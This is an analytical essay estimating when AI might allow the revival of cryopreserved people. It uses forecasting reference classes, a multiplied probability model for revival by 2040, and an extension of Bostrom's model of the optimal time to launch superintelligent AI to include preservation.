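Todd estimates that the AI progress company leaders forecast took up to three times as long as they promised. Applying the same factor to Amodei's forecast that most disease could be cured in 5 to 10 years gives a range of 5 to 30 years. This is only a rough guide, since Todd looked at forecasts made months ahead, and medicine has been slower to change than software. Amodei would still be broadly right about what AI could do after such a delay, but many people who were counting on his dates would have died.

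Radiology is a weaker precedent for revival than it appears, because replacing radiologists would mean changing how thousands of hospitals work and how insurers pay them, while a first revival would need one team and one patient. Medicare's billing rules could delay later revivals without delaying the first.

### Whether better AI would remove the delays

People who expect early revival can reply that radiology software and Watson were primitive, and that much better AI won't have the same problems. They are partly right. A general model that reads every kind of scan would replace dozens of separate ones, and today's language models understand doctors' notes far better than Watson did. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argues that a job survives until AI can do all of its tasks. If so, adoption could be slow for years and then speed up suddenly, and the past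 decade would be a poor guide to what follows.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could already replace many radiologists with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients*. The article itself argues that AI is not ready to replace them in any meaningful way. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* cites a government projection that the country will have only 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. The college represents radiologists, so it has an interest in the outcome, but a shortage would also give hospitals a strong reason to let AI do more.

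Better AI would not automatically change the rules. Mousa notes that a developer who retrains an approved model must get new approval. Faster progress could make this worse, because a model might be out of date by the time doctors were allowed to use it. Powerful AI could prepare the evidence for regulators and suggest better rules, but people would still have to accept them.

A biopsy can show that a model was wrong about a tumor, but there may be no way to check an AI's reconstruction of a memory that only the preserved person had, and better AI might make this problem harder to notice. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which specialists who saw a computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers on a set of mammograms, while another group found 68% without them. Many seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the scan was clear. Researchers working on revival could likewise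 trust a convincing reconstruction too much, especially if the AI had been right about everything they could check. To guard against this, they would need to test the method on animals or volunteers whose memories they had recorded beforehand, and those tests would take time however capable the AI was.

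## Estimating the chance of revival by a given year

Most recent forecasts of what AI could do were too cautious, but medical breakthroughs usually came later than experts expected, and nobody has fully kept a promise of revival or an end to aging. An estimate based on only one of these records depends mostly on which one the forecaster chooses. It is safer to split the forecast into parts, judge each part by the record that fits it best, and then combine the results.

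### What to compare revival with

A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters compare a new forecast with, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the predicted event happened. Every event belongs to many classes, so its probability can change depending on how someone classifies it, as Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. Philosophers usually raise this problem against people who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek argues that it also affects rival views, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief.

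The choice of reference class can greatly change the estimated chance of revival by 2040. One such class is long-range technology forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted wait. A forecast made in 2026 of revival in 2040 would therefore succeed if revival came between about 2036 and 2044. By this standard, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded. The table compares that figure with those for narrower classes.

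| Reference class | Record | How revival by 2040 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's two test-score forecasts for the end of 2026 | AI beat both a year early | Likely |
| Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers | About 80% correct | Likely |
| Technology forecasts that Mullins checked | 37% successful | Doubtful |
| Promising discoveries in basic medical science | 5 of 101 led to a licensed treatment in about 20 years | Slow |
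| Promises of revival, life extension and related advances whose deadlines have passed | None of 9 fully kept | Hopeless |

The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. If one in ten such promises came true, there would still be a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of seeing no full success in nine. The record is good evidence against a base rate of 50%, but nine cases are too few to tell a rate of 10% from zero.

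With enough cases, forecasters can test which reference classes predict best. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check whether age or occupation better predicts their claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions like these, but cannot solve it for a single one. The first revival is a single event, so by this argument the tools cannot solve the problem for a forecast of when it will happen.

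Forecasting from past cases works very well for familiar tasks. *Inside outside view* describes an experiment in which students who pictured how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so they would probably have predicted better by recalling when they had finished in earlier years than by planning in detail. The economist Robin Hanson thinks forecasters should also use past cases to predict the distant future. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the set of past cases that supports its view.

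Yudkowsky's objection is persuasive here because revival differs greatly from every case in the table, whereas one year's Christmas shopping is much like another's. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo recommends naming the specific method used instead of saying "outside view", because people use that term for many different methods. Naming the method at least makes it possible to argue about which cases someone counted.

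An unprecedented cause can justify departing from a base rate if separate evidence shows that it removes whatever made the earlier forecasts fail. Anyone who predicted AI progress in 2023 from the record since 1950 would have expected another disappointment, but AI's results on many tests were already improving quickly. Powerful AI would remove the shortage of skilled researchers, but it might not remove the waiting that experiments require or people's mistakes about how complicated biology is. It is therefore reasonable to use AI's recent record to estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and to depart from the record of medical forecasts only as far as results in medicine justify.

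### How far past accuracy carries over

For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers. He wanted to study people who were not famous for having been right. Most of the predictions were made at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time, and Robert Heinlein about 35% of the time. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very easy, such as that there would be no time travel. He predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it.

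Karnofsky concludes that casual long-range predictions are mediocre but not worthless, and that forecasts of advanced AI deserve more weight because people have put much more work into them. This is a fair argument about when advanced AI will arrive, but it applies much less to the date of revival, which few people have studied.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, is more doubtful that past hit rates teach much. Being right half the time is good for forecasters who claimed 50% confidence but poor for those who claimed 90%, and most gave no probabilities. Many forecasts are also too vague to score. For example, RAND's 1964 forecast of "general immunization" failed if it meant protection against nearly all infections, but may have succeeded if it meant vaccines against several common ones. Mullins found that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, but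 Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, is not convinced by that comparison.

Mullins also found that 48% of forecasts from numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16% of forecasts from expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, so the gap may reflect that study's difficult subjects more than its method. A more useful source here is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This suggests giving biostasis experts more weight on whether revival is possible than on its date.

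The best test of expert judgment over 25 years comes from world politics. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become declared nuclear powers and which borders would change. Each score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the others' 0.092.

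Expertise therefore helped with one subject but not with another that seemed equally suitable. Tetlock and colleagues had deliberately chosen events that change slowly, the period turned out to be calm, and only 47 people took part. Revival is harder to forecast because no one has ever had a forecast of it confirmed and learned from the result. Averages of many people's forecasts beat most of the individuals, and averaging helped most at 25 years. This finding probably applies to revival too.

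The same experts also gave nuclear war lower odds than the other forecasters, and scored better because no nuclear war occurred. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse than the others. Someone who gives revival a 0% chance will likewise have a perfect record until the first revival, so even a long record of this kind would not show that 0% was right.

### An estimate for 2040

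Take the event to be the revival by the end of 2040, by repair or emulation, of at least one person now in storage. Four conditions have to hold. Powerful AI must arrive early enough, which here means by 2036. The best-preserved patients must still hold the necessary information. The lag must be short enough for researchers to succeed by 2040. Finally, storage must last, and someone must be willing to pay for the attempt and take the risk. The estimate is then

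chance of revival = arrival × information × lag × storage and willingness.

| Condition | Optimist | Cautious forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by 2036 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The information survives | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| The lag is short enough | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Storage and willingness last | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of revival by 2040 | about 8% | 1% | 0.01% |

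These inputs are illustrative, though some resemble survey answers. The 0.4 is close to the neuroscientists' median for emulating a well-preserved animal, and the 0.25 is close to the physicians' median for a person preserved under ideal conditions. The figures should be lower for a typical patient, but the first revival requires only one well-preserved person.

The lag matters most. The optimist's probability for it is 15 times the sceptic's, compared with 8 times for information, 4 times for arrival and 1.6 times for storage. Setting each of the optimist's probabilities to 100% in turn gives the same order. The optimist's 8% chance of revival would rise to 26% with certainty about the lag and 19% with certainty about the information, but only to about 10% with certainty that powerful AI will arrive by 2036.

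The lag is also the input with the least evidence. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the unavoidable delay is 3 years and research becomes ten times as fast, the formula L = d + N/s gives revival by 2040 only if unaided researchers would have needed 90 years or less. The neuroscientists' median answers gave human emulation a 10% chance within about 50 years and a 50% chance within about 100, so the chance that 90 years would be enough is somewhat below 50%. If research becomes only five times as fast, the limit falls to 45 years and the chance to below 10%. Both estimates may be too high, since some of the neuroscientists may already have allowed for AI, and the first person emulated might not be someone now in storage.

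### Why the inputs depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Otherwise a forecaster can easily count the same risk twice. For example, a lag figure taken from a general forecast of revival would already allow for lost information. Splitting a forecast into many steps can also make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of only 11% if they are independent, but success at one step often makes the next more likely.

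Arrival and lag are closely linked, because an earlier arrival leaves more time for revival. Suppose the optimist's 0.8 combines a 40% chance of powerful AI in 2028 with a 40% chance in 2036. The optimist gives revival a 50% chance within the 12 years remaining after 2028, but only 10% within the 4 years after 2036. These average to the 0.3 in the table. The optimist's overall estimate doubles to 16% if powerful AI arrives in 2028 and falls to about 2% if it doesn't.

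The chance that memories have survived is also linked to how long it will take to learn to read them. If memories are stored in the visible structure of synapses, they are more likely to have survived and easier to read. If they depend on fine molecular detail, the chance that they survived and the chance of being able to read them by a given year should both be lower.

AI affects storage in opposite ways. A short wait is safer, because small yearly risks add up. Tetlock and colleagues give the standard formula for the chance that something happens at least once in T years, when its yearly chance is f:

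1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the yearly risk of losing the patients is 1%, the total risk is 13% by 2040 and 52% by 2100, so earlier revival would reduce it. But an AI disaster could kill preserved people along with everyone else, and if AI arrives early, there may be less time to make it safe.

These links affect how to combine different people's views. Averaging the final answers of the three forecasters in the table, with equal weight, gives 2.9%. Averaging their inputs first and then multiplying gives only 1.1%, because that method ignores that someone who is right to be optimistic about one condition is more likely to be right about the others. Averaging the final answers is better, though the result comes almost entirely from the optimist.

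A later deadline gives AI more time to arrive and researchers more time to work, but it also gives storage more time to fail, and it cannot restore lost information. For 2100, the cautious forecaster might use 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 7%. The Metaculus estimates of 2% before 2050 and 6% before 2100 rise more slowly than this forecaster's. They are almost exactly what the compounding formula gives for a constant yearly chance, which is odd because the yearly chance should rise as research advances.

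### How much the date matters to the living

Expected dates also affect how much danger people might accept in order to get powerful AI sooner. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* begins with a choice between launching superintelligent AI now and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation raises that to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

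(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%.

Bostrom assumes in this simple case that rejuvenation is available immediately. If it takes L years, and people keep dying at the old rate in the meantime, life expectancy after a launch that does not kill everyone becomes

40(1 − e^(−L/40)) + 1,400e^(−L/40).

With a ten-year lag, this figure is about 1,099 years, and the threshold falls only to about 96%, even though 22% of people die waiting. With a 50-year lag, 71% would die waiting, but the threshold is still 91%. It stays high because the survivors gain so many years that they dominate the average.

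That average does not show what happens to people who are old or ill. The table applies the same formula to people with less time left, with their yearly risk of death held constant for simplicity.

| Years left on average without AI | Threshold if cures are immediate | Die during a ten-year lag | Threshold with a ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 22% | 96% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 86% | 97% |
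| 2 | 99.9% | 99% | 82% |
| 1 | 99.9% | almost all | 6% |

Bostrom argues that the old and ill should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and cannot wait. This is right if cures follow immediately, but if they take ten years, someone with a year to live would almost certainly be dead by then, so launching now offers that person very little in return for the risk. People often cite the dying as the reason for haste, but the case for haste depends far more on a short lag for the dying than for the average person.

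The 97% is also a break-even point, not a recommended level of risk. In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date under his formula is about nine years away, when the risk would be 19%. Launching immediately would still be better than never launching, but not as good as waiting the nine years.

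Bostrom's analysis assumes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would object that extinction prevents those generations from ever living, whereas a delay only postpones the benefits of AI. Bostrom acknowledges that if future generations count, very long delays can be best, provided they make extinction less likely. A life 35 times as long also may not be worth 35 times as much, and few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Allowing for this makes the recommended waits somewhat longer. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

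### Preservation as an alternative to haste

Bostrom's model treats everyone who dies before the launch as lost. This assumption conflicts with Zeleznikow-Johnston's argument that preservation would reduce the pressure to rush AI. Bostrom accepts a similar point about medicine, writing that if anti-aging treatments sharply reduced deaths, it might make sense to launch AI in 50 years, after much more safety research.

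Adding preservation to Bostrom's model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In the case used here, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The added assumptions are that everyone who dies during the delay is preserved and that a successful AI can revive a fixed share of them at once.

| Share of preserved people revived | Best time to wait before launching AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9 years |
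| 10% | 10 years |
| 25% | 12 years |
| 50% | 17 years |

A modest chance of revival therefore weakens the case for haste only a little, and a good chance substantially. The argument also depends on preservation being common. About 170,000 people die each day and almost none are preserved, so preservation at its present scale barely changes how much society as a whole loses by waiting.

A person with a year to live would gain almost nothing from cures that arrive ten years after powerful AI, but might gain something from good preservation even if revival took a century. The benefit of preservation depends mainly on whether the information needed for revival survives and storage lasts, and much less on whether revival comes by 2040.
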